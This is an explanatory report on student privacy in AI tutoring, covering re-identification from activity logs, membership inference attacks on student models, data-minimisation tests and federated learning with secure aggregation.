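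In the secondary school data, knowing four minutes when a student was active was enough to single out 91.3% of students, or about 687 of the 752. An outsider could plausibly learn four such minutes from social media posts about studying, or by sitting next to the student. Unicity, the share of people singled out, was lower in the larger public datasets. It levelled off below 0.6 for Duolingo and below 0.3 for EdNet, probably because larger datasets contain more people with overlapping activity. But these are averages, and in a dataset the size of Duolingo's, even a unicity of 0.1 would single out more than 11,000 people.

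Unicity measures how easily a log could identify someone. To actually re-identify a student, an outsider must also have the times right. The test also assumes that the outsider knows the student is in the dataset, which is easy to know when the logs come from a single school.

Replacing times recorded to the minute with dates left almost nobody unique in three of the four datasets, even to an outsider who knew eight of the dates. In the university course, several students remained exposed because they didn't open the materials every day. Using only dates may protect students in a knowledge-tracing dataset with little loss in prediction, since the calculation for Ana needed the order of her answers but not the time of day. A publisher could keep the order by numbering each student's answers. The sequence of exercises might still identify Ana to someone who had watched her do them, so it would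 need its own test.

Ito and colleagues then asked 19 undergraduates, all BookRoll users, whether they would share their data with outside researchers. Most agreed to share even their raw data, although five said they would change how they used the system. One would keep the material open to look studious, and another would take fewer notes to avoid showing a lack of knowledge. After the researchers explained that a code would replace each name, nobody expected to behave differently.

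Finally, they told the students how easily the coded logs could identify people, which none of them had known. Five reconsidered sharing, and four of those still willing to share planned to change what they posted on social media. A survey of nineteen volunteers can't show how common such reactions are, and people don't always do what they say they will. But it does show that at least some students consent to "anonymous" data sharing only because they don't know the risk.

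Students who opt out also change what researchers find. To see how much, the team had three language models write plausible analyses of study habits from the same four datasets. Each analysis was a linear regression that predicted how strongly a student kept to particular times of day. For each effect, the team estimated the smallest group of students whose removal would reverse its direction or change whether it was statistically significant. Across the datasets, removing fewer than 10% of students changed a substantial share of the effects.

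The 10% are the students whose absence would most damage that particular result. A larger share of the students surveyed, 5 of 19 (26%), had second thoughts, but real opt-outs are unlikely to be exactly the students who matter most to the result. The estimates were also rougher for the two small BookRoll datasets. The study therefore shows that honest warnings could distort later research, but not that they have. Ito and colleagues use "third-party access effect" for any difference between what outsiders learn from data and what they would have learned if outside access had not changed it.

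Keeping students ignorant of the risk is a poor way to avoid the effect, and it stops working once a breach makes the news. A school would do better to lower the risk first, for instance by releasing logs with dates instead of times to the minute, and then tell students what risk remains. Ito and colleagues did not ask their students about date-only logs, so nobody knows whether such logs would have reassured the five.

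### Free text needs its own test

The text of a student's messages can't be made less precise by rounding, as a timestamp can. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous accounts by what their owners had written. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

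The writers were users of sites such as Reddit and Hacker News, who leave a lot of public text to compare. A twelve-year-old has probably left less, so these percentages don't apply to tutoring transcripts. However, re-identifying someone from their prose used to take an investigator hours, and a threat model that still relies on that effort as protection is out of date. The owner of a set of transcripts should treat it as identifiable until someone has tested it against a current language model.

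### Test whether a model reveals its training data

A vendor can keep every log private and still expose students through the model. *Membership inference* means determining from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. It often works because a model tends to fit its training records better than new ones, for example by predicting them with more confidence.

Learning that a student was in a model's training data can reveal something private about them, though it is often harmless. For example, if a vendor trained a model only on students who receive reading support, someone who learns that Ana was in the training data also learns that she receives it. A parent could also test whether a child's answers were in the training data to support a complaint that a company had used them without permission.

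Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave the standard measure of this leakage:

leakage = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of members (records that were in the training data) that the tester correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the tester wrongly flags. Leakage is the first rate minus the second. If a tester flags 70 of 100 members and 20 of 100 non-members, leakage is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A perfect test gives 1. Flagging every record gives 1 − 1 = 0, and flipping a coin gives 0 on average.

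Most attacks give each record a score, so the result depends on the threshold the tester sets for flagging one. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports the largest difference across all thresholds, which assumes the attacker picks the best one.

The measure can mislead because it ignores how rare members are among the people an outsider checks, a problem that *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) raises. In the example, 70 of the 90 flagged records (78%) belong to members. If the outsider instead checks 1,000 students of whom only 10 are members, the same attack flags 7 members and 198 others. Only about 3% of those flagged are then members, although leakage is still 0.50.

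A low leakage score can also hide a high risk to a small group of students. An attack that flags 5% of members and no non-members has a leakage of just 0.05. So does an attack that flags 55% of members and 50% of non-members, which is barely better than guessing. But every student flagged by the first attack is a member. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that this is why testers often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. A vendor's report should include both this rate and the leakage.

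### What a skills chart added to the attack

Many platforms show students a radar chart of their skills, drawn from the knowledge-state vector. In *P-MIA*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this chart makes membership inference easier. They trained three neural cognitive diagnosis models (NeuralCD, KSCD and KaNCD) on public exam data, then attacked them. The black-box attacker had the model's predicted probability for an answer and the student's real answer. The grey-box attacker also had the knowledge-state vector, which software could recover from an image of the chart with an average error of 0.01 to 0.03.

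The table gives the AUC of the attacks, with members as the positive cases. Math1 contains high school exam answers from 4,209 students, and FrcSub contains 536 students' answers to fraction subtraction problems.

| Model and dataset | Black-box attack | Neural attack without the vector | Same neural attack with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCD, Math1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| NeuralCD, FrcSub | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
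| KSCD, Math1 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| KSCD, FrcSub | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| KaNCD, Math1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| KaNCD, FrcSub | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

For NeuralCD on Math1, AUC rose from 0.82 with the black-box attack to about 1.0 with the grey-box attack. The black-box attack used a different kind of classifier, which could explain part of the gap. It is not the main explanation, because the same neural attack did much worse without the vector in every row (middle column). Assuming equal numbers of members and non-members, the black-box attack's accuracy of 76% corresponds to a leakage of about 0.52, and the grey-box attack's 100% to a leakage of 1.

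The appendix to *P-MIA* gives good reasons to be suspicious of the attack's perfect score. Hou and colleagues trained the attack on records from one group of member students and one group of non-members. They tested it on new non-members but reused the same records from the same members. Because each student's vector is almost unique, the attack may have memorised which vectors belonged to members without learning any pattern that would identify members outside its training data.

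The non-members were unusual too. These models contain a layer of student embeddings, as *PrivacyCD* (2025) describes. If the model never trained on a student, that student's vector may be mostly random starting values, which are easy to tell from a trained profile. A real platform would be unlikely to show a student a chart of those values. It is harder, and matters more in practice, to tell which of two students with sensible-looking profiles was in the training data.

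The datasets are also small and simple. Each student answered only 20 questions, and FrcSub has so few students that the results in the table are based on about 27 members. The attacker must already know for certain that some students were members, which is more likely for an insider or a rival company than for a classmate. The Math2 results, from a third exam dataset, call for even more caution. The main results list identical Math2 figures for KSCD and KaNCD, almost certainly because of a copying error, since the appendix gives KaNCD an attack AUC of only 0.76 to 0.79.

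*P-MIA* makes a strong case that the vector carries extra information about training, but its near-perfect scores probably overstate what an outsider could do on a working platform. A vendor can run a fairer test by training the attack on some member students and testing it on others, with non-members who have real profiles of their own. It could also repeat the test with charts that show three broad bands instead of exact scores. Ana would lose little from seeing "developing" instead of 0.31. Hou and colleagues did not test rounding, and they used their attack mainly to check methods for removing students' data from models.

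### What a failed attack proves

A test attack shows only the minimum that the data or model exposes. Even if it finds no students, a different attack or an outsider with more knowledge or effort might find some. Cohen made three re-identifications, for example, but might have made more with a better LinkedIn account.

A model that does as well on new students as on those it trained on can still expose who was in its training data, although vendors sometimes cite this performance as proof that it hasn't memorised anybody. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, is enough to make membership inference work but isn't necessary. They built models that performed almost normally on new data and still revealed exactly which records they had trained on. They did this by tampering with the training method, so the result doesn't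 show that ordinary well-fitted models leak as badly.

Only a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, sets an upper limit on what every possible attack can achieve. Attacks are still useful for testing whether a vendor has kept its guarantee. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) describes the goal of a privacy audit as refuting a claimed guarantee. With a privacy budget of ε = 1, for example, an attack with a 5% false positive rate should find at most about 14% of members. If it reliably finds 30%, the claim or the software is wrong.

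### Measure what is new to the outsider

An outsider who already holds some stolen student records may want to learn about the students whose records they don't have, which is a broader question than membership inference answers. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (Lu and Sridharan, 2026) proposes a measure for this case. The tester specifies which part of the data the outsider already holds and which facts are sensitive. Predictability is how much better the outsider can predict those facts about the remaining people after seeing the released result, so lower values mean better privacy.

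Suppose a platform has 200 students and a thief has stolen 100 profiles, all from a reading-support group. The thief knows nothing about the other 100 students, so the best guess is that each has a 0.5 chance of needing support. The platform then announces that exactly half of its 200 students need support. The announcement names nobody, but the thief already has the profiles of all 100 who do and can conclude that none of the others need support. The squared error of the guess falls from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0, so the announcement has a predictability of 0.25 on this dataset.

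Now suppose the thief had stolen 100 profiles at random and found that 52 of those students needed support. The thief would naturally guess 0.52 for the rest. After the announcement, the thief would correct this to 0.48, because 48 of the other 100 need support. The average squared error would fall by only (0.52 − 0.48)² = 0.0016. The same announcement is about 150 times less revealing here, because the thief could already estimate the answer.

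Lu and Sridharan prove through cases like these that predictability and differential privacy measure different things, and that a release can do well on one and badly on the other. In the first case, adding a little noise to the announced share could give each student differential privacy while still letting the thief learn almost everything about the group. They suggest using the two measures together.

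If thieves have already taken a school's data, this is a more realistic starting point than an outsider who knows nothing. But the work is theoretical, and nobody has yet tried the measure on student records. The practical formulas are approximations for large datasets, and a single class is a small one. The tester also has to guess how the outsider got the data, and as the example shows, a wrong guess can change the result enormously. The basic measure averages over everyone whose record the outsider lacks, so a good average can hide one badly exposed child. Lu and Sridharan describe a version for subgroups, which a school could use to check students with disabilities or a rare home language separately.

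## Measure how much each kind of data improves prediction and learning

An AI tutor that collects less student data exposes less in a breach and leaves less to delete afterwards. But before dropping a field, its designer needs to know what that field contributes. A general claim that more data improves personalisation is not enough, because it leaves out which data help and by how much.

### The removal test

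In a removal test, or ablation, researchers train the same model with and without one category of data, keeping the students, the model's settings and the answers it has to predict the same. Ideally, the model trains on students' earlier work and predicts their later work, because a tutoring system has to predict future answers from past work.

Here is an invented result for a platform that trains on answers from September to February and predicts the answers from March.

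| Data the model may use | AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.780 | |
| Everything except demographics | 0.779 | 0.001 |
| Everything except answer history | 0.690 | 0.090 |

Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, the model ranks one fewer pair correctly without demographics and 90 fewer without the answer history. To predict well, the platform clearly needs past answers but has almost no reason to ask about Ana's family.

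The loss of 0.001 may be random variation. Training usually starts from random values, so the same model gets a slightly different AUC each time it is trained. For *CaRe-KT* (2026), a knowledge-tracing model, the standard deviation over three runs on one dataset was 0.0019. A developer should therefore repeat the training and testing several times before trusting a small difference.

Categories can also substitute for each other. If home language and reading speed carry much the same information, removing either one barely worsens predictions, but removing both may worsen them a lot. The test therefore has to be repeated after each deletion. It also works on what a model stores. For example, Tertulino and Almeida found that their student embeddings added little.

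### From dropout prediction to data minimisation

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) predicted which students at a large American university would not return after a year, using models with and without four attributes: gender, minority status, high financial need and being the first in the family to attend college. They trained the models on earlier intakes and tested them on the 2018 intake. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without them. For residential students, it was 83.9% either way.

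The attributes alone predicted very little about dropout at this university. Gender was partly predictable from the remaining data, so deleting the gender field would not fully remove gender from a student's profile.

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) tested data minimisation, a legal duty in Europe, by giving film recommenders only some of each user's ratings. With 15 random ratings per user, and on average 79% of the data withheld, one recommender's typical error rose from 0.915 to 0.963 on a rating scale of 0.5 to 5, while another's rose only from 0.818 to 0.828. Recommendation quality fell much more for some users than these averages show, so a system can meet a quality standard on average while failing it for individuals.

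In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) searched for the smallest part of each user's history that kept 98% of the recommender's ranking quality for that user. With the best search method for each case, they had to keep between 15.5% and 67.3% of the data, depending on the model and dataset. When they allowed no loss, they had to keep at least 97.8% for one model. The amount of data that is "necessary" therefore depends heavily on how much loss someone is willing to accept.

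A tutoring platform could use this method, but not the percentages, because they come from data on films and songs. The search starts with the full history, so it shows what a platform can delete after collecting it. To find out what data it never needed to collect, the platform would also have to train without that data.

### Answer history

Students' past answers improve prediction. Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, tested several models on ASSISTments data from 2009. A model that used only the skill each question tested had an AUC of 0.623. Models that also used the student's earlier answers scored between 0.672 and 0.747. Some of this gap comes from differences between the models, so it doesn't measure the effect of earlier answers alone.

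A second experiment, on 2015 data, used the same type of model and the same test answers throughout. The AUC was 0.684 with one previous answer and 0.705 with twenty. A simpler version that counted right and wrong answers among the twenty, but ignored their order, reached 0.691, so about two-thirds of the gain came from information about order.

In *CaRe-KT*, cutting each student's own history from the latest 100 answers to the latest 10 lowered AUC by only 0.006 to 0.010 across three datasets. But the model also looks up other students' histories, and removing that feature lowered AUC by 0.009 to 0.077. To support these lookups, it keeps every student's complete history in memory. The system therefore keeps all of Ana's record to help predict her classmates' answers, even though predicting her own takes little of it. A removal test that covers only the history of the student being predicted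 would miss this exposure.

Longer answer histories don't always improve prediction. In *Disentangling Knowledge States with Ability and Proficiency Modeling for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), the model tended to do best on sequences of 50 to 150 answers, although AUC varied by only about 0.03 between length groups on most datasets. These groups contained different students, so sequence length may not explain the difference.

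The language models in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) scored between 0.5 and 0.6 whether they saw 50 or 400 earlier answers. Llama 3.3, one of the models tested, is now old, and newer models may make better use of the data. But a vendor that sends a student's entire log to a language model should be able to show that this helps.

### Clicks, surveys and feelings

Researchers often use activity records to predict dropout. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) compares 14 models on 32,593 enrolments at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. It treats dropout as a process that develops week by week, not as a fixed trait of a student's background. To test how removing data affects prediction, it therefore groups demographics with prior academic records and keeps weekly activity as a separate category.

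The models that update every week use summaries, such as how active a student has been and how recently, so they don't need the exact time of every click. Predicting dropout is also a different problem from choosing Ana's next fraction exercise, so these models don't justify tracking her activity in a tutor that never predicts dropout.

*Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026), a study of a university computing course, reached its best AUC, 0.740, by combining early marks, a few background details and platform logs. Adding survey answers about students' motivation and previous computing experience did not improve the AUC and often lowered it. One likely reason is that motivated or experienced students already do better on early quizzes, so their marks contain much of the same information.

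Data about feelings need particular care because accurate predictions can expose a lot about a student. *Predicting Symptoms of Amotivation and Anhedonia among University Students* (2026) predicted loss of motivation and loss of pleasure, both of which can be symptoms of mental illness. Travel distance and the number of places visited contributed most to the predictions, and removing either group of features cut AUC by about 21%. Location data can therefore reveal something about a student's mental health. The study did not test whether such data help students learn, and a tutoring company would need separate evidence of that before collecting location, facial expressions or signs of attention.

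### Why better prediction may not improve learning

Suppose Ana's messages let a model refine its estimate of her mastery from 0.775 to 0.82. If the platform moves students on at 0.9, she gets the same exercise as before. Better predictions improve her learning only if they lead the tutor to make a different choice, and that choice teaches her more than the old one would have. Some useful predictors are also beyond a tutor's control. A record that Ana practises late at night might predict her mistakes well, but giving her an easier fraction exercise won't change when she practises.

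Learning therefore has to be measured separately from prediction. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutors. The AI tutors planned their lessons from a pre-test. The study didn't test whether a longer student record would have helped, but it suggests that a tutor can start teaching usefully without one.

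### The Taipei trial

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how personalised practice affected exam performance. They enrolled 1,047 students from ten Taipei high schools in a five-month Python course in 2025. Every student had the same videos, bank of problems and AI chatbot. They randomly assigned half the students to get practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that chooses actions to maximise a score over time) picked the difficulty of each problem.

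The algorithm estimates three numbers for each student in each module: their starting level, the best level they could reach and their learning speed. It measures level as the number of serious attempts a student would need on a reference problem, so lower is better. After each problem, it updates the level:

new level = best level + (old level − best level) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). If a student now needs 5 attempts, could eventually need only 2, and has a speed of 0.2, an easy problem would lower the number of attempts needed to 2 + 3 × e^(−0.24), or about 4.4. A very hard one would lower it to 2 + 3 × e^(−0.84), or about 3.3. The formula assumes that harder problems teach more. The researchers scored the algorithm on how well the difficulty suited the student's current level, so that it would not always choose the hardest problem.

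Students took the final exam on paper, without AI or other digital help. Among the 770 students analysed, those with personalised practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis left out students who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or followed a different version of the programme, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

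Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time and made more attempts. This extra effort may explain the gain, though the researchers can't be sure because they did not assign effort at random.

The platform logged chat messages, code edits, saved versions, submissions and movements between pages, with the time of each. A survey collected data on students' backgrounds, parents' education, motivation and previous Python experience. Students signed in through city accounts linked to their official academic records, but the researchers received only de-identified data.

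The trial compared personalised practice with a fixed order. It did not compare a full log with a smaller one, so it does not show that the tutor needed all this data. On data from a pilot study, the researchers did compare predictions with and without a language model's ratings of students' chat quality and its counts of their meaningful code changes. Including these measures raised the AUC for telling fast learners from slow ones from 0.637 to 0.724, although the test covered only 102 records from ten students.

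Although the same measures raised AUC by almost 0.09, in a simulation they raised the algorithm's score for choosing suitable problems only from 0.935 to 0.942, where 1 is perfect. The algorithm still scored 0.926 when every student started with the same estimates, taken from other students' past work, because it could adjust to each student during the module. The simulation assumed that students learn as the formula describes, so real students might benefit more or less from the extra data.

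### When dropping an attribute hides unfairness

One argument for keeping sensitive attributes is that nobody can check for unequal errors between groups without them. Suppose 100 students drop out from each of two groups, and a model identifies 70 from the first and 40 from the second. After the school removes a field from the data, the model identifies 75 and 35. The gap has grown from 30 to 40 percentage points, but the overall rate is still 55%, so a removal test that measures only the overall rate would show no loss.

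Yu and colleagues found such gaps among residential students, and the gaps were similar whether or not the model used the four attributes. They could measure the gaps only because they had data on these attributes. They recommend including the attributes in the model, partly because doing so moved groups with higher dropout rates slightly down the risk ranking. They consider this a small gain in fairness, but that is debatable when the ranking decides who gets help, because students from those groups may then get less.

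Checking for bias justifies holding the attributes, but not giving them to the tutor. A school can keep them in a separate store, with different staff and passwords, and link them to predictions only for an audit. The audit would report error rates for groups large enough that no student stands out. A thief could still steal both stores and join them, but separate storage is much safer than copying a disability code into every learner profile.

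An audit may also show that a model needs more data about some students. Biega and colleagues point out that European law requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited, which can mean collecting more from under-represented groups. A tutoring system might, for example, collect more practice answers from students who speak a rare language at home, without asking more questions about their families.

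### Data from other platforms

It is still unclear whether a profile assembled from several platforms improves learning. In *A Frugal Model for Accurate Early Student Failure Prediction*, Gagaoua, Brun and Boyer (2025) tested a similar question by adding data from a previous course to a model that predicted 694 Open University students' success on their next assignment. The extra data improved accuracy at five of ten points in the course, reduced it at four and made no difference at one. Average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7%.

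Gagaoua and colleagues also built a model that fetched the older data only when its first prediction seemed unreliable. It did better than the other two, but they tested it on only one course, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. Both courses were at the same university, and combining their records is easier than combining records from different companies. The study again measured prediction rather than learning.

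Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students to a tutor with the joined profile or the same tutor without it, then giving both groups the same exam. A simple trial would need about 390 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2 standard deviation gain that Liu and colleagues require. This is feasible, since the Taipei trial was roughly that size.

### Decide what to collect and how long to keep it

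The evidence supports reasonable starting points for an ordinary tutor. The time limits are judgements, so each platform should test them on its own students.

| Data | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Skill, right or wrong, and order | The latest 20 to 50, then only mastery estimates |
| Activity | Weekly totals, if the school predicts dropout | Until the course ends |
| Chat and written work | A score or short note that changes the teaching | Original text for up to four weeks |
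| Demographics | Only what a fairness audit needs, in a separate store | Until the audit is finished |
| Motivation surveys | Nothing, unless a removal test shows a benefit | Until that test ends |
| Location, faces and attention | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Other platforms' records | Nothing outside a trial with consent | Until the trial ends |

Developers also need older answers to train the model, but not necessarily from every student. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, distinguishes between keeping fewer records and keeping less detail in each. Using fewer students' records lowers total exposure but does little for the students who remain in the dataset. Removing clock times and free text from the training logs protects those students too, so developers should do both.

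The school and vendor should agree on the largest acceptable loss in predictive performance before they see any results. They might allow a drop of 0.01 in per-student AUC and require a separate check on the students whose predictions worsen most. If they set the limit afterwards, the vendor can call any loss too large and keep all the data. If Ana is among the few students who need a longer history, the platform can keep more of her answers without keeping more of everyone else's.

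## Train without collecting students' records

Even a tutor that keeps only Ana's latest 50 answers needs older answers from many students to train its model. Usually the developer copies them all to one server, where a thief can take them together. In *federated learning*, devices or institutions train a shared model on their own records and send back only model updates. It is one of the most common approaches to privacy in education, according to the survey *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026). It reduces the exposure of student data because nobody collects the answers in one place, but the updates still carry some information about the students.

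### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In federated learning, this happens in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to a selection of students' devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on the answers stored there, which changes the numbers slightly.
3. Each device sends back its changed numbers and keeps the answers.
4. The server averages the numbers it receives, and the result is the next model.

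The standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg, gives more weight to devices with more training examples. If device 1 has n₁ examples and returns the value w₁ for some parameter, and so on for the others, then

next value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. Ana's tablet has 30 examples and returns 0.60, while Ben's has 10 and returns 0.40. The next value is (30 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.40) / 40 = (18 + 4) / 40 = 0.55. The server does this for every parameter, then starts another round. Training often takes hundreds of rounds.

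The server never receives Ana's answers, but it can sometimes work them out from how they changed the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from phone keyboards. A model that predicts the next word often has a parameter for each word that changes only if the user has typed that word, so the server can tell which words the user typed by checking which parameters changed. If a tutoring company trained a model on students' messages in this way, the server could learn that a particular child had typed the name of an illness.

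### How secure aggregation hides an update

The server needs only the two totals, 18 + 4 = 22 and 30 + 10 = 40, to calculate the average. *Secure aggregation* gives it the totals without the separate values. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so each masked value looks random.

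Suppose the limit is 100 and the secret number is 62. Ana's tablet holds the value 18 and sends 18 + 62 = 80. Ben's tablet holds the value 4 and calculates 4 − 62 = −58, which wraps around to 42, so it sends 42. The server adds 80 and 42 to get 122, which wraps around to 22, the correct total of 18 and 4. A real round needs many more than two devices, because anyone who knows Ana's value can subtract it from the total to get Ben's.

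If Ben's tablet goes offline before it sends anything, nothing cancels the 62 in Ana's value. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by having the devices give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance. The remaining devices can then help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask protects a device whose value arrives after the server has marked it as offline. The method works even if a third of the devices drop out. With about 1,000 devices and a million parameters, each device sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protection.

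Secure aggregation fails when only one student changes a parameter. If Ana's tablet changes the parameter by 0.12 and no other device changes it, the total change is 0.12, and the server can trace it to her. Student embeddings have this problem because each one belongs to a single student. The parameters for a rare skill might have it too, in a round where Ana is the only student who has practised that skill.

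The embeddings also leak to other students' devices. In the plain version of the method, the server sends the whole model to every selected device, so Ben's tablet receives Ana's embedding. *SecEmb* (2025) describes a way for devices to fetch only the rows they need from a large table without revealing which ones, but it requires two servers that do not work together to break the protection. It still can't hide what Ana contributes to a total if no one else contributes to it.

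These protections also depend on the server. It is usually assumed to follow the protocol, though its operator may try to learn what they can from the messages it receives. Bonawitz and colleagues also consider a server that falsely reports which devices have dropped out, and protecting against that requires more devices to stay connected. A fully dishonest server could fill a round with devices it controls and subtract their values from the total to get Ana's.

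### What federation cost on ASSISTments

Tertulino and Almeida measured the performance loss by treating each of the 1,159 students in their 2009–2010 ASSISTments data as a separate device. Their neural network predicts whether a student will answer at least 70% of the upcoming questions on a skill correctly. Its inputs are the student's past success rate, the number of questions the student has answered, how well all students have done on the skill, and an embedding, or list of learned numbers, for each student and each skill.

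The researchers trained the network on the first 80% of each student's history and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 1,000 rounds with 115 students in each, so each student took part about 100 times. They then trained the same network on pooled records and repeated everything with ten different random starts.

| Model | AUC | Per-student AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, pooled records | 0.788 | 0.736 |
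| Same network, federated | 0.777 | 0.734 |
| Logistic regression, pooled records | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Logistic regression, federated | 0.779 | 0.720 |
| Skill's past success rate, no training | 0.699 | 0.720 |

Federated training lowered AUC by 0.011, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.019 given the chance involved in which students were in the test. Per-student AUC fell by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. For 89% of students, the first skill selected was the same under the pooled and federated networks. The other 11% would have started with a different exercise, though not necessarily a worse one.

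Most of the performance loss therefore came from comparisons between students. That loss could matter to a school that ranks a class to decide who gets extra help, but would make little difference to Ana's next fractions exercise. Logistic regression, a much simpler model that used only the three summary figures, lost almost no performance under federation. But it ranked each student's skills no better than the skills' average success rates did.

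With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the federated network also overestimated mastery, predicting it in 77% of cases when the true figure was 64%. A platform that relied on this cut-off would move students on too early. Tertulino and Almeida recommend setting the cut-off on separate data or using only the order of the skills.

The researchers simulated all of this on stored data, so they did not test practical problems such as tablets running out of battery. They proposed secure aggregation but did not measure its overhead. A school would also have to wait for a good model, since AUC was only 0.668 after 100 rounds and 0.752 after 500. The data came from a single American maths platform more than fifteen years ago, and the researchers removed students with fewer than 50 answers, so the performance loss could be larger for newcomers or in other subjects.

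The researchers also tested FedProx, a variant that penalises large differences between each device's model and the shared model. At their best rounds, FedAvg and four versions of FedProx had AUCs within about 0.003 of one another. But two of the FedProx versions varied widely between rounds, and one of these ranked cases worse than chance in 40% of rounds. Its best AUC, 0.775, was close to the others', but it agreed with the pooled network on the first skill for only 64% of students. The training settings on the devices caused the variation, not FedProx itself. A vendor should therefore show results from all rounds, because a model that scores well in its best round can still be unsafe to use.

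### Why the student embeddings did not learn

FedAvg averages the whole table of student embeddings, although each device's data affects only one row. In a round with 115 students, Ana's tablet adjusts her row and the other 114 return it unchanged. If her tablet raises a number in that row from 0.50 to 0.62, and every device has the same number of examples, the average rises by only 0.12 / 115, or about 0.001. She also takes part in only about one round in ten.

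Tertulino and Almeida found that the average row, which had a length of 5.6 at the start, moved by 0.01 in 1,000 rounds, compared with 2.5 when the network trained on pooled records. The federated network's input for each student was in effect 32 random numbers, and its AUC was 0.731. The AUC reached 0.777 only with weight decay, a common technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Weight decay mostly erased the random numbers in the student embeddings without replacing them with anything useful.

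One remedy is to average each row only over the devices that use it. This trained the embeddings but did not improve predictions. AUC on the test data stayed at 0.777 with the same settings and fell to 0.767 after separate tuning. Half the students had nine or fewer training examples, and embeddings trained on so few described the students' past performance but did not predict how they would do later. Embeddings might be more useful on a platform with longer student histories.

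When the researchers removed the student embeddings from the federated network, AUC was still 0.777. In a second test, where they used later answers to choose the best round, removing the embeddings raised AUC from 0.767 to 0.777. The network could still adapt to each student because the student's device calculates their success rate and number of answers. The parameters for each skill, trained across many students, help the network rank that student's skills.

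Removing the student embedding also removes the most identifying parameter, which secure aggregation cannot hide. This exposes less about Ana with no measurable loss in performance, so with data like these there is little reason to keep the embedding. A designer who still wants one can train it on the tablet and never send it to the server.

### Errors that make federation look better or worse

These results replace an earlier analysis, whose figures should no longer be cited. Tertulino and Almeida explain the mistakes that can occur in such comparisons, and a buyer can check a vendor's evidence for them.

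- The model's inputs can contain the answer. Suppose Ana got 6 of 10 questions right, and the model must predict her two answers on fractions. Leaving those two out of her success rate seems fair, but the rate is then 4/8 if she got both right and 6/8 if she got both wrong, so it gives the answer away. With inputs like this, one model's AUC was 0.928 on validation data and 0.719 on later answers. The inputs should come only from work done before the answers that the model has to predict.
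- The two sides can use different kinds of model. The earlier analysis compared decision trees trained on pooled data with a federated neural network, so it couldn't separate the effect of federation from the effect of the model. Both sides need the same design.
- The F1 score can reward a model for predicting success too often. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that are correct with the share of actual successes that the model finds. Because 64.3% of the test cases were successes, predicting success every time gives an F1 of 2 × 0.643 / 1.643 = 0.783. The federated network scored 0.813 and the pooled one 0.806, although the pooled one had the better AUC.
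- The federated side can have unsuitable settings. With the earlier analysis's settings, the network's AUC was 0.775 on pooled records and 0.630 under federation. This made federation look about thirteen times as costly as it did after tuning.

### Federate by student or by school

Federation by student makes sense only if the answers stay on the student's device. ASSISTments grades answers on a central server, so the server already holds the records, and training on tablets would not remove them. For platforms like this, Tertulino and Almeida suggest federation by institution. Each school grades and stores its own students' answers, and only the model updates leave the school.

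Giving every district its own data store can limit breaches like PowerSchool's. Training without collecting students' records also removes an objection to separate stores, because the vendor can still train one model on all of them. Separate stores help little, though, if one vendor login opens them all.

Averaging model parameters across schools can work poorly when the schools differ. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedCD*, trained a cognitive diagnosis model with FedAvg across five schools, and it did much worse at the school whose students got the most answers wrong. In their own method, student embeddings and the part of the model that turns mastery into predicted answers stay in each school. Schools share only the parameters that describe exercises, and the server gives more weight to schools where the model makes larger errors.

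On data from 21 schools, this raised AUC over plain FedAvg by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the type of model. The gain came mainly from keeping parameters in the schools, since ordinary averaging of the exercise parameters worked about as well. As with ASSISTments, nobody needed to share the most personal part of the model.

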